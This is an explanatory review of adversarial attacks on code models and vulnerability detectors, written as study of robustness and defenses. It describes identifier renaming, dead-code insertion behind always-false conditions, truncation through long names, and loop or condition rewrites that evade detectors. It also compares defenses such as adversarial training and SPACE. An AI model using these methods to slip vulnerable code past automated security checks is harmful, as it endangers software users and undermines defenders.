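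That explains why both models were vulnerable but not why ASTNN was worse. One possible reason is that ASTNN takes the largest value when it combines vectors, so a single name with an extreme vector can determine part of a statement's representation. The LSTM averages its states over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of each one. The study didn't test this explanation, and the models differed in other ways. ASTNN had much smaller layers and a larger vocabulary (8,878 entries against the LSTM's 5,000), which may have given MHM more names to choose from. The result shows that reading a tree doesn't protect a model from renaming, but not that it makes the model more vulnerable.

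The tree did provide modest protection against attacks that produce invalid code. Zhang and colleagues also tried GeneticAttack, a method designed for English sentences. It fooled the LSTM on 92.5 percent of programs, but only 11 percent of those rewrites were valid code. It couldn't attack ASTNN, because ASTNN has to parse a program before processing it, and the parser rejects invalid code.

The programs MHM generates all compile, but *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) argues that people find their identifier names unnatural and that developers would not accept such code. This objection matters when a person reviews the code, but much less when the code goes straight into an automatic filter.

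### Seven models, three tasks

Two models are a small sample of architectures. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) used a framework called CARROT to test seven models on classifying programs, detecting duplicated functionality, and predicting defects.

| Model | What it reads | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, LSTM | Tokens | Recurrent |
| CodeBERT | Tokens | Pretrained transformer |
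| LSCNN | Statement structure | Convolutional |
| TBCNN | Syntax tree | Convolutional |
| ASTNN | Syntax tree | Recurrent |
| CDLH | Syntax tree | Recursive, designed for finding duplicates |

Unlike MHM, CARROT's attack uses the gradient to guide its search. With edits to single tokens, it reduced the models' performance by 87.2 percent on average, compared with 75.5 percent for MHM. It also used fewer queries per successful attack, 192 compared with MHM's 457. Even random edits reduced performance by more than 40 percent.

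In defect prediction, the attack reduced F1 to almost zero for the GRU and LSTM, which read tokens, for ASTNN, which reads a tree, and for LSCNN, which reads statements. ASTNN and the LSTM had differed by 21 points in program classification under MHM, a weaker attack. A ranking of architectures under a weak attack may therefore depend as much on the attack as on the architectures.

Retraining on the attack's output raised robustness, meaning the performance that remains under attack, to 5.3 times its original level on average, and to 13.8 times for the LSTM in program classification. The LSTM's multiple is so large partly because its robustness started low, at no more than about 7 percent, given that robustness can't exceed 100 percent.

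### Training on one edit and testing on another

These retraining results mostly come from tests with the same attack that produced the training examples, but a real attacker could use a different one. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) examined what happens when the attacks differ.

The study used six pretrained transformers that read a C function as tokens and predict whether it contains a vulnerability: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBART, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It also defined eleven transformations of the functions. Ten are specific edits, such as renaming the parameters, reordering them, inserting code that never runs, adding or removing comments, and moving the body into a separate function. The eleventh applies one of the ten at random to each function.

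Risse and Böhme measured how each detector's score changed in three situations. In the first, they transformed only the test functions. In the second, they also transformed the training functions in the same way. In the third, they trained with one transformation and tested with a different one, covering all 110 such pairs. The table shows the average change in points on two collections of functions.

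| Situation | Devign (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test functions transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same transformation in training | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different transformation in training | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the transformation used in the attack recovered about two thirds of the lost performance. Training on a different transformation made the detectors slightly worse, on average, than training on ordinary code did.

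The size of the increase in loss depends on how it is measured. Risse and Böhme report that the loss grew by 30 percent on Devign and 77.5 percent on VulDeePecker, but these figures seem to be averages of each detector's percentage increase, so a detector that started with a small loss can raise the average a lot. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. Measured in points, the average loss on VulDeePecker grew by a little over a third. All six detectors did worse on Devign, but two of the six did slightly better on VulDeePecker. It is therefore less certain that the training did harm than that it failed to help.

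The losses are small, partly because nobody searched for the most damaging version of each function. Risse and Böhme also used each model's best test score from ten rounds of training, which makes every row of the table look better. Hort and colleagues' valid transformations did much more damage, changing about half the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART on Devign, while the same two detectors lost an average of about 2 points of accuracy in Risse and Böhme's tests. The difference may come from the edits, since some of Risse and Böhme's eleven, such as extra white space, hardly affected any model.

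When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on a random mixture of nine edits and tested them on the tenth, the detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, several of the edits resemble each other, so training on one kind of inserted comment may have prepared a model for another. Similar overlap may also explain the finding that training with one transformation protects against sequences of several, since those sequences came from the same list of eight transformations.

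Risse and Böhme used only augmentation, so their experiment doesn't rule out that adversarial training on worst cases might carry over better. The results on five-word names are evidence against this, at least for code2seq, which had trained on worst cases and still lost a third of its F1.

Teaching a detector to ignore small edits is also risky, because the fix for a vulnerability is often a small edit. Risse and Böhme paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions and gave them to detectors trained on ordinary data. The average accuracy was 43 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the labels are wrong (23 of 100 supposedly vulnerable functions that they checked by hand had no vulnerability). Even so, the detectors had clearly learned little about what makes a function unsafe, so making them more stable would not make them more useful.

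All six detectors read tokens, so the study cannot show whether training carries over better in a tree or graph model. The results for GraphCodeBERT, the only one that also uses data flow, are inconclusive. Of the six, it lost the least performance on Devign and the most on VulDeePecker when only the test functions changed.

A different input format, though, would make adversarial training unnecessary for some of these edits. Four of the ten only add or remove comments or white space, which parsers normally discard before a tree or graph model receives the program. One of the four pastes code from the training set into a comment. It was among the most damaging edits in the study, lowering the detectors' accuracy on Devign by 2 to 11.5 points, but it would not change the output of a model that takes only the syntax tree as input. The other two most damaging edits, reordering the parameters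 and adding an extra function, would still change the tree.

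## Pretrained transformers under renaming and code insertion

All six detectors in Risse and Böhme's study were pretrained transformers. Such models are trained on millions of functions before being adapted to a task, but they still depend on particular variable names. Attacks that only rename variables often fool them, as do attacks that insert code that never runs. It is hard to say which design is most robust, because the ranking changes with the task, the dataset and the attack.

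### What each model learned to predict

An encoder lets every token attend to the tokens on both sides and produces one vector per token, which suits classification. A decoder generates text from left to right, so each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. An encoder-decoder processes the program with its encoder and generates the answer with its decoder.

The five models in the table date from 2020 and 2021. They are far smaller than current models, but much of the research on attacks uses them, and Li and Tang used encoders of this kind to build their attack against larger models.

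| Model | Type | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Encoder | Hidden tokens in code and comments; which tokens the training software had replaced |
| GraphCodeBERT | Encoder with data-flow nodes | Hidden tokens; missing data-flow edges; which token each node belongs to |
| CodeT5 | Encoder-decoder | Hidden stretches of text; which tokens are names; hidden names |
| PLBART | Encoder-decoder | The original text, from a corrupted copy |
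| CodeGPT | Decoder | The next token |

CodeT5's training task of predicting hidden names is the most relevant to renaming. The training software replaces every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder, and the model must recover the name from the rest of the code. In `sumArray`, for example, a variable starts at zero, grows inside a loop and is returned, and the model would have to predict `total`. This trains the model on code whose names carry no information, but it also teaches a close link between names and what code does, which could make a misleading name more harmful.

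GraphCodeBERT has the same network as CodeBERT but adds a node to the input for each occurrence of a variable. A mask then sets some of the attention weights to zero:

```
token and token    may always attend to each other
node i to node j   only if i = j or data flows from j to i
node and token     only if the token is part of that occurrence's name
```

In `sumArray`, the node for the returned `total` can attend to the node for `total += v` but not directly to the node for `values`. A marker at the start of the input, whose vector the classifier uses, can attend to everything.

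This mask doesn't protect the model from edits, because the ordinary tokens still attend to one another without restriction, so an attacker's name can affect all of them in one layer. Renaming also changes the nodes themselves. In the published code, each node's initial vector is the average of the vectors for the pieces of its variable's name. Bielik and Vechev made their graph networks more robust by removing connections, whereas GraphCodeBERT keeps all of CodeBERT's connections and adds more.

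### Name pieces and the input limit

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT split code into subword tokens using byte-pair encoding, which keeps common strings of characters whole and cuts rarer ones into pieces. By renaming a variable, an attacker can therefore choose how many input positions it takes up.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* uses this C function as an example:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
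{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

If the tokenizer splits names at underscores and keeps the underscores as pieces, the function has 19 pieces, 2 of which (11 percent) belong to the variable `buffer`. The random search MHM fooled the model by renaming this variable to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which has 7 pieces. The variable then takes up 14 of the function's 31 pieces, or 45 percent. ALERT, the attack that the paper introduces, fooled the model with `queue`, which is no longer than `buffer`. ALERT replaces each piece of a name with another piece, so its names generally stay about as long as the originals.

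Both models accept at most 512 pieces and cut off the rest. Suppose a function has 480 pieces and uses a one-piece variable name 10 times. Replacing it with a seven-piece name adds 60 pieces, which pushes the last 28 past the limit. If the flaw is in that part, a vulnerability detector never receives it. Inserting code can have the same effect. The experiments below do not separate truncated programs from those the model processed in full, so truncation may account for some of the successful attacks.

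### ALERT's natural-looking names

ALERT renames only local variables, and it uses the pretrained model underneath the victim to suggest the names. It hides each piece of a name, takes the model's most likely replacements in that context, and keeps the 30 combinations whose vectors are closest to the original's. It then ranks the variables by how much the correct answer depends on them:

```
importance = Σ_i [ p(y | program) − p(y | program with occurrence i hidden) ]
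```

The sum covers all occurrences of the variable, so a name that matters little in any one place can still rank high if it appears often. ALERT goes through the variables from most to least important, and for each one it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct answer. If it reaches the last variable without success, it switches to the genetic algorithm. Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names scored close to 4 and MHM's about 2.

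The table shows accuracy before the attack and ALERT's success rate, both in percent.

| Task and language | CodeBERT accuracy | GraphCodeBERT accuracy | ALERT on CodeBERT | ALERT on GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction, C | 63.76 | 63.65 | 53.62 | 76.95 |
| Clone detection, Java | 96.97 | 97.36 | 27.79 | 7.96 |
| Authorship attribution, Python | 90.35 | 89.48 | 35.78 | 61.47 |

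Data flow is associated with lower vulnerability in clone detection, where the model must decide whether two methods do the same thing, but with vulnerability 23 and 26 points higher in the other two tasks. The models were almost equally accurate in all three tasks, so accuracy does not explain the differences.

Differences between the tasks might explain some of these results. Data flow is good evidence of what a method does, so a clone detector that has it may need names less. A programmer's choice of names is a clue to authorship, so renaming should hurt a model more if it relies more on names. This reasoning doesn't work as well for vulnerability prediction, where data flow ought to help. But the C functions came from Devign, where 64 percent accuracy is only about 10 points better than always answering "non-vulnerable", so neither model had learned much that could survive an attack.

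The attack also differed slightly between the two models, because ALERT takes its candidate names from each victim's own base model. The authorship test was small, and its success rates correspond to 39 and 67 of 109 files. This is a clear difference between these two trained models, but it is little evidence of how much the gap would change with a second training run.

### Inserting code that never runs

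*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphCodeAttack, which attacks the same trained models by inserting code. It runs the attacked model on a collection of programs and looks for syntax-tree fragments that occur mainly in programs that receive one particular prediction. It then picks a fragment that the target program lacks, uses a separate language model to turn it into code, and inserts that code where it will never run, for example behind a condition that begins with `false &&`.

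They compared GraphCodeAttack with ALERT and with the version of CARROT that renames variables at random. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Model | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 61.2 | 48.5 | 33.7 |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 84.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Vulnerability prediction | CodeBERT | 77.4 | 62.0 | 53.6 |
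| Vulnerability prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 79.9 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 40.1 | 10.8 | 27.3 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 5.3 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

GraphCodeAttack succeeded 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for each of the other attacks. Transformers that take code as text are therefore vulnerable to code insertion as well as renaming.

It is less certain that the syntax of the inserted code misleads the model. The code also contains names, strings and calls that a language model chose to suit the surrounding program, and any of these could mislead a model that reads tokens. Random dead code of the same length would have been a useful control, but both rival attacks only rename variables.

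Nguyen and colleagues count which code fragments appear most often in successful attacks. They conclude that GraphCodeBERT relies more on data flow than CodeBERT does, because all of its top fragments involve variables, while several of CodeBERT's involve only control flow. But they label two of the fragments as control flow alone for CodeBERT and as control flow plus data flow for GraphCodeBERT, so the contrast may be partly due to inconsistent labelling.

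GraphCodeBERT's data-flow nodes do not automatically protect it against dead code. The unused line `int spare = 0;` adds no data-flow edges to `sumArray`, but a dead branch that mentions `total` would, because the data-flow graph includes branches that never run. A preprocessing step could easily delete a branch whose condition begins with `false &&`, but an attacker could instead use a condition that a simple tool cannot recognize as always false.

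GraphCodeBERT was more vulnerable than CodeBERT to all three attacks in authorship attribution and vulnerability prediction. In clone detection, it was far less vulnerable to ALERT and GraphCodeAttack, but only slightly less vulnerable to CARROT's random names. So even in clone detection, data flow did not protect against every kind of renaming. For code search, where the model finds a function that matches a description, *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* reports that a fixed set of rewrites lowered GraphCodeBERT's average score by 6.6 points and CodeBERT's by 5.5.

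### Five attacks on three models

ALERT looks much weaker in a larger comparison. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) tested five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, using more than 100 million queries in all. The tasks, all in Java, were clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarizing a method in one sentence.

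MHM and WIR-Random choose new names at random, but WIR-Random first ranks the variables by importance and goes through them only once. ACCENT takes the names whose vectors are closest to the original's. StyleTransfer leaves names alone and tries up to 500 versions of each program with edits such as exchanged loops, swapped statements and dead code. (One of its eight edits adds a log statement, which changes the program's output.)

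| Task | Model | MHM | WIR-Random | ACCENT | ALERT | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 47.13 | 35.00 | 21.58 | 14.48 | 0.42 |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 43.90 | 35.43 | 23.55 | 6.59 | 0.27 |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 45.89 | 30.23 | 51.64 | 9.10 | 0.68 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 57.12 | 18.17 | 31.10 | 4.23 | 21.97 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 29.68 | 13.11 | 24.95 | 4.75 | 9.04 |
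| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 25.09 | 22.23 | 35.07 | 17.28 | 25.58 |
| Summarization | CodeBERT | 93.80 | 79.84 | 64.85 | 48.58 | 29.97 |
| Summarization | CodeGPT | 87.11 | 52.90 | 21.17 | 23.50 | 6.71 |
| Summarization | PLBART | 90.76 | 62.00 | 53.73 | 54.37 | 14.45 |

CodeGPT has the lowest attack success rate in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its average rate is 25.5 percent, compared with 35.9 for PLBART and 37.9 for CodeBERT, and Du and colleagues conclude that it is generally the most resistant. Much of this lead comes from summarization, where CodeGPT wrote the worst summaries before any attack.

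The lead also depends on the datasets. Du and colleagues later ran ALERT on a second dataset for each task:

| Task and dataset | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, BigCloneBench | 14.48 | 6.59 | 9.10 |
| Clone detection, Google Code Jam | 6.85 | 20.42 | 36.67 |
| Vulnerability detection, OWASP | 4.23 | 4.75 | 17.28 |
| Vulnerability detection, Juliet | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
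| Summarization, CodeSearchNet | 48.58 | 23.50 | 54.37 |
| Summarization, TL-CodeSum | 31.87 | 52.66 | 55.27 |

On all three second datasets (Google Code Jam, Juliet and TL-CodeSum), CodeBERT was the most resistant and PLBART the least. BeamAttack, which Du and colleagues developed, produced the same ranking there. CodeGPT's resistance therefore seems specific to certain datasets and attacks rather than a general property of decoders.

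The architecture of a decoder gives no obvious reason to expect it to resist renaming. A new name cannot affect the tokens before it, but a classifier built on a decoder normally uses the vector of the last token, which every name in the program can affect.

ALERT's success rate can also depend more on the dataset than on the model. Against CodeBERT as a vulnerability detector, it was 53.62 percent on Devign, 4.23 percent on OWASP and 0.14 percent on Juliet. The rate on Devign is at least 49 points higher than on the other two, while the rates for different models attacked on the same dataset differ by at most 31 points. CodeBERT was 98.7 percent accurate on OWASP and 64 percent on Devign. OWASP and Juliet are test suites written to evaluate security tools, while Devign's functions come from two real C projects. The test suites' code may contain clues to the label that renaming does not change.

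### Random names and natural names

Averaged over all nine cases, MHM succeeded 57.8 percent of the time, WIR-Random 38.8 percent and ALERT 20.3 percent. Du and colleagues infer that random names are more effective than names chosen to suit the context. But these attacks also search differently, so the names might not be the reason for the difference in success rates.

MHM beat ALERT in all of Du and colleagues' tests, probably because it could use random names while ALERT was limited to natural ones. When *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* restricted MHM to the same natural names as ALERT, ALERT won on both models and all three tasks, by between 5 and 29 points, so its search method isn't worse. The search budget can't explain MHM's advantage either, because ALERT made about 1,950 queries per program, more than MHM's 1,610 and nine times as many as WIR-Random's 213.

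Du and colleagues suggest that random names produce programs unlike anything in the training data. Random names can also split into many more pieces than the originals, as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` does, while ALERT's names can't easily do this. Limiting MHM to random names with the same number of pieces as the originals would show how much of its advantage comes from the extra pieces.

ACCENT chooses new names whose vectors are close to those of the originals, yet it beat WIR-Random in four of the nine cases and MHM in two, with only about 160 queries per program. Such names can evidently still be harmful.

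### Summaries and method names

Attacks on code summarization succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, compared with 24 percent for clone detection and 23 percent for vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they generate text than when they classify. All three models showed the same order under the ALERT attack on the second datasets.

The success criteria differ, however. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, while an attack on a summary succeeds only if the new summary scores zero on BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a reference summary. The models' original scores were only 15 to 19 out of 100, so many summaries probably had little overlap to begin with, making zero easier to reach.

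A second experiment suggests a more specific cause. Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT again but let MHM rename at most three identifiers, all from one part of the program.

| Where the names come from | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 17.90 | 19.81 | 88.81 |
| `return` statements | 11.26 | 10.60 | 29.77 |
| `if` statements | 23.37 | 21.07 | 32.40 |
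| `throw` statements | 13.39 | 7.37 | 27.12 |
| `try` statements | 23.89 | 15.24 | 30.77 |
| `for` statements | 26.05 | 18.40 | 35.14 |

MHM ruined 89 percent of the summaries when it renamed identifiers in the method's header, and 27 to 35 percent when it renamed identifiers elsewhere, which is not far above the rates for clone detection. A name like `sumArray` nearly summarizes the method, so a model can do well by paraphrasing the name. Most of the weakness of summarization in this test comes from that shortcut, which generating text does not by itself require.

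A new method name also removes evidence that a human reader would use. If `sumArray` becomes `sendMail`, a person who reads only the header will also misunderstand what the method does. A good model would detect that the body doesn't match the name.

StyleTransfer was the weakest attack on average, but it beat ALERT on all three models in vulnerability detection. It almost never succeeded in clone detection. Du and colleagues think this is because the training data already contains pairs of clones that differ by added, deleted or reordered statements, so the models were in effect trained on the attack. In another test on BigCloneBench, CodeBERT's clone detector still failed 40 percent of the time when GraphCodeAttack chose the inserted code. Training on such clones may not protect a model against code that an attacker selects for it, though the two tests used different trained copies of CodeBERT.

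### CodeT5 and edits that can break the program

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) tested CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The tasks were translating C# into Java, repairing faulty Java methods and summarizing PHP functions. The attack hides each token in turn to find the influential ones, then uses CodeBERT to generate substitutes.

Many of CodeAttack's edits don't have to preserve what the program does. It can insert, delete or replace an operator, a category that includes brackets and semicolons. It can also replace a number, a string or a keyword, or rename a variable in one place only. In one of the paper's examples, it changes the C# type `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in type. Three people checked a sample of the rewritten programs and found that only 70 percent of the C#, 60 percent of the Java and 76 percent of the Python was syntactically correct.

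If an edit turns a plus into a minus, a faithful translation will also contain a minus, so it will score lower against the original reference. Some of the measured drop in score may therefore come from faithful translations rather than model errors.

The first two tasks use CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares syntax and data flow. The last column shows the average number of tokens the attack changed.

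| Task | Model | Score before | Score after | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 89.3 | 2.55 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 97.7 | 1.68 |
| Translation | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 98.0 | 1.64 |
| Repair | CodeT5 | 61.13 | 53.21 | 99.4 | 2.11 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 61.33 | 52.02 | 99.4 | 1.64 |
| Repair | GraphCodeBERT | 62.16 | 51.97 | 99.5 | 1.67 |
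| Summarization | CodeT5 | 20.06 | 11.06 | 82.8 | 10.1 |
| Summarization | CodeBERT | 19.76 | 10.88 | 88.3 | 2.57 |
| Summarization | RoBERTa | 19.06 | 10.98 | 87.5 | 2.62 |

Jha and Reddy call CodeT5 the most robust of these models and credit its training to predict hidden names. The translation scores fit that claim, but the summarization scores fit it less well. On summarization, CodeT5 lost slightly more BLEU than CodeBERT, and more than RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was trained on ordinary English. But the attack on CodeT5 had to change four times as many tokens, and it failed more often. CodeT5 seems harder to attack, even if successful attacks harm it as much.

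A simpler possible explanation is that CodeT5 has a pretrained decoder. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders, so generating text with them requires adding a decoder and training it only on the target task. A fair test would be to train CodeT5 with and without its task of recovering hidden names, then attack both versions with consistent renaming.

GraphCodeBERT lost 28 points on code translation, more than twice as much as CodeT5. Jha and Reddy attribute this to its reliance on relations between variables. That is plausible for this attack, because a variable renamed in only one place no longer matches its other uses, and the data-flow edges between them disappear. Renaming a variable throughout its scope, as ALERT does, preserves those edges, so their loss can't explain why GraphCodeBERT did badly under ALERT.

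### Training models to treat renamed code alike

Contrastive pretraining tries to remove the dependence on names before the model learns any task. ContraCode (2021) applies rewrites that preserve behaviour to produce several versions of a program, and trains the network to give them similar vectors. ContraBERT (2023) continues the training of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in a similar way. The usual loss is:

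```
loss = −log [ exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / ( exp(z · z⁺ / τ) + Σ_k exp(z · z_k / τ) ) ]
```

Here z is the vector of a program, z⁺ is the vector of a rewritten version, and the z_k are the vectors of other programs. The constant τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are 100 other programs, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the original. If the renamed version has a similarity of 0.9, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.35. Raising the similarity to 1 raises the fraction to 0.60, so the network can lower its loss by ignoring the new name.

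The loss covers only the rewrites that the training software applies, and it averages over them instead of using the worst case. Fine-tuning can also make the network depend on names again if they predict the labels in the new task.

SPACE, the method in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, works during fine-tuning instead. It adds a small disturbance δ to the vectors of the names and looks for the one that hurts most:

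```
min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, E(x) + δ, y) ]
```

E(x) contains the vectors for every piece of program x, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. SPACE leaves keywords unchanged and applies the same disturbance to every occurrence of a name, as a consistent renaming would. The disturbed vectors need not correspond to any real name, so the search can follow the gradient directly instead of going through whole names, as DAMP must.

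The table compares SPACE with simpler methods on GraphCodeBERT as a vulnerability detector. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 55.17 | 76.95 |
| With rewritten programs added | 63.47 | 56.24 | 75.91 |
| Worst-case disturbance of all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 73.53 |
| Random disturbance of names | 65.08 | 50.27 | 69.54 |
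| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 65.89 |

SPACE lowers ALERT's success rate by 11 points and raises accuracy by 2 points, but ALERT still overturns two thirds of the correct answers. Random disturbances confined to names achieved about two thirds of SPACE's improvement against ALERT, more than worst-case disturbances of all tokens did. Restricting disturbances to the parts of the input an attacker can change therefore seems to have helped more than finding the worst disturbance.

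The first row may not come from the same setup as the others. Its success rates for MHM and ALERT match those in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* to two decimals, although the model's accuracy is slightly different. If the rates come from that paper, some of the 11 points could be due to differences between two trained models. The rows below it are a safer comparison, and SPACE is still the best of them.

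SPACE helped much more against fixed rewrites. In code search, it reduced the average drop in CodeBERT's score from 5.5 points to 1.9 and in GraphCodeBERT's from 6.6 to 2.1.

Fine-tuning on an attack's own output has better reported results. After training on ALERT's examples, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT correctly handled about 90 percent of a set of adversarial programs that had all fooled them before. However, those programs were generated by attacking the models before fine-tuning, and a real attacker would search for new programs that fool the fine-tuned models.

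Nguyen and colleagues tested models trained on ALERT's examples on held-out programs from ALERT and other attacks. In authorship attribution, GraphCodeBERT got 96 percent of ALERT's programs right, but only 2.5 percent of CARROT's and 2.7 percent of GraphCodeAttack's. CodeBERT got 87 percent of ALERT's programs right and did much better than GraphCodeBERT on the other two attacks, with 68 percent for CARROT and 61 percent for GraphCodeAttack. In clone detection, both models got at least 90 percent right on every attack's programs.

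## Vulnerability detectors: graph networks and transformers under structural rewrites

Most of the attacks on pretrained transformers changed names or added dead code. Rewriting loops and conditions should be a harder test for graph networks, because it changes the graph. Two studies that tested both kinds of vulnerability detector seem to disagree about which is weaker.

In *NatGVD*, rewriting loops and conditions made the graph network ReVeal miss 53 percent of the vulnerable functions it had flagged before, while the transformer LineVul missed only 2 percent. In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) ran C and C++ functions through a standard code formatter, which changes only the layout. LineVul's accuracy fell from 93 to 59 percent, while ReVeal's stayed at 64 percent. The two results are compatible because the studies made different edits and counted different errors.

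### What a rewrite does to a code property graph

Many graph-based detectors start from a code property graph, which combines a function's syntax tree with edges for control flow and dependence. Control-flow edges connect each statement to those that can run next. Data-dependence edges show how data flows between statements, and control-dependence edges connect a condition to each statement it controls.

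Take this piece of C:

```c
if (n > max)
    n = max;
else
    count++;
```

Negating the condition and swapping the branches gives an equivalent version:

```c
if (!(n > max))
    count++;
else
    n = max;
```

The syntax tree gains a node for `!` between the `if` and the comparison, so a message between those two needs an extra step. The branches swap places, so the control-flow edge for "true" now leads to `count++` instead of `n = max`, and the control-dependence edges change in the same way. Only the data dependences stay the same.

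Renaming `n` changes the labels of two leaves but no edges. A detector can remove this effect by replacing every name with a symbol such as `VAR1` before it builds the graph.

*NatGVD* measures the difference by average degree, the average number of edges per node. Three renaming attacks, including MHM and ALERT, changed it by at most 0.004 percent, while the study's own rewrites raised it by 10.9 percent.

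This confirms that renaming does not change the graph's shape, but average degree is a poor measure of what negation does. If negation adds two nodes and two edges to a graph with 100 nodes and 200 edges, the average degree falls slightly, from 4 to 3.96, even though control now flows to different branches. The 10.9 percent increase must come mainly from other rewrites, perhaps splitting a compound condition, which can duplicate a whole block of code. The rewritten programs were also twice as long as the originals on average, so their length may have contributed as much to the detectors' errors as the shape of their graphs did. The study takes the larger change in the graph as a sign of a stronger attack, but it does not report how often the renaming attacks succeeded against these detectors.

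### Evasion rates for five detectors

*NatGVD* tested three graph networks and two transformers. Devign, which shares its name with the dataset, and ReVeal both run a GGNN on a code property graph but differ in the layers that turn the node vectors into an answer. ReGVD runs a graph convolutional network on a graph of code tokens, with node vectors from GraphCodeBERT. LineVul is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on source text. UniXcoder, the other transformer, was pretrained on data that included syntax trees.

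The attacker in this study learns only whether the detector flags a function, not how confident it is. The software therefore generates many versions of each function without guidance from the model. It applies each rewrite at one place or several, and combines rewrites in pairs. For UniXcoder, 178 vulnerable functions yielded nearly 29,000 versions, or about 160 per function. An attack on a function succeeds if the detector misses at least one of its versions. The last two columns give evasion rates in percent.

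| Detector | Input | Test data | One rewrite in one place | All rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Code property graph | Devign | 17.73 | 33.33 |
| ReVeal | Code property graph | Devign | 39.34 | 53.04 |
| ReGVD | Graph of tokens | Devign | 27.71 | 36.02 |
| UniXcoder | Text | Big-Vul | 7.30 | 13.48 |
| LineVul | Text | Big-Vul | 1.81 | 2.07 |

The study concludes that graph-based detectors are highly susceptible to these rewrites and that models without graphs may be more robust.

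Its results for individual types of rewrite are more complicated. Each rate below is for one rewrite made in one place. The rates seem to count only the functions where that rewrite is possible, because several of ReVeal's rates exceed its 39 percent for all single rewrites combined.

| Type of rewrite | Devign | ReVeal | ReGVD | UniXcoder | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `k += 3` to `k = k + 3` | 3.18 | 41.67 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 0 |
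| Swapping the sides of a comparison | 1.88 | 46.63 | 4.96 | 2.70 | 0 |
| `while` loop to `for` loop | 11.11 | 35.80 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.64 |
| `for` loop to `while` loop | 17.45 | 37.29 | 6.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Negating a condition | 16.56 | 49.15 | 29.91 | 8.19 | 1.62 |

Devign's results fit the theory that damage to the graph causes the errors. Its predictions rarely changed when a rewrite affected only an expression, but changed more often when the rewrite affected a loop or a branch.

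ReVeal does not fit this pattern, because it missed over 40 percent of functions after a change as small as `k += 3` to `k = k + 3`, which changes neither control flow nor dependencies. ReVeal probably made many of its correct predictions by a narrow margin, so almost any change could flip them. Some of the changed predictions could also be noise from rebuilding the graph, which neither this study nor that of Rabin and colleagues measured.

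Devign and ReVeal use the same kind of network on similar graphs, and the attacker used the same data against both. Their rates for the `k += 3` rewrite still differ by more than 38 points, so using a graph network cannot by itself explain ReVeal's weakness.

Most rewrites worked less well when applied in several places at once than in one. An attacker who changes one place at a time gets a separate attempt for each place, and therefore more versions to try, so this result does not mean that larger edits do less harm.

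### Are the graph networks weaker?

The test data is the biggest obstacle to that conclusion. All three graph networks were tested only on functions from Devign, and both transformers only on functions from Big-Vul, which covers 348 projects.

The choice of data can matter more than the difference between these detectors. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT differed between Devign and the OWASP test suite by almost as much as the rates for ReVeal and LineVul differ here. Running LineVul on Devign, or ReVeal on Big-Vul, would have been a much better test.

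Models also tend to be less accurate on Devign. Evasion rates for weak and strong detectors are not comparable, even though they exclude functions that the detector missed from the start, because a weak detector's correct answers include more lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Low accuracy also made the GGNN look unusually sensitive to switch-to-if rewrites on the method-naming task.

UniXcoder adds little evidence about graphs. The study calls it a graph-based model and lists the syntax tree as its graph structure, but an appendix states that UniXcoder does not use graph-related inputs on downstream tasks. For vulnerability detection, it receives only the function's text, so the comparison with LineVul is between two transformers that take text as input but were pretrained differently. UniXcoder's 13.48 percent is also fairly imprecise because it corresponds to 24 of the 178 functions.

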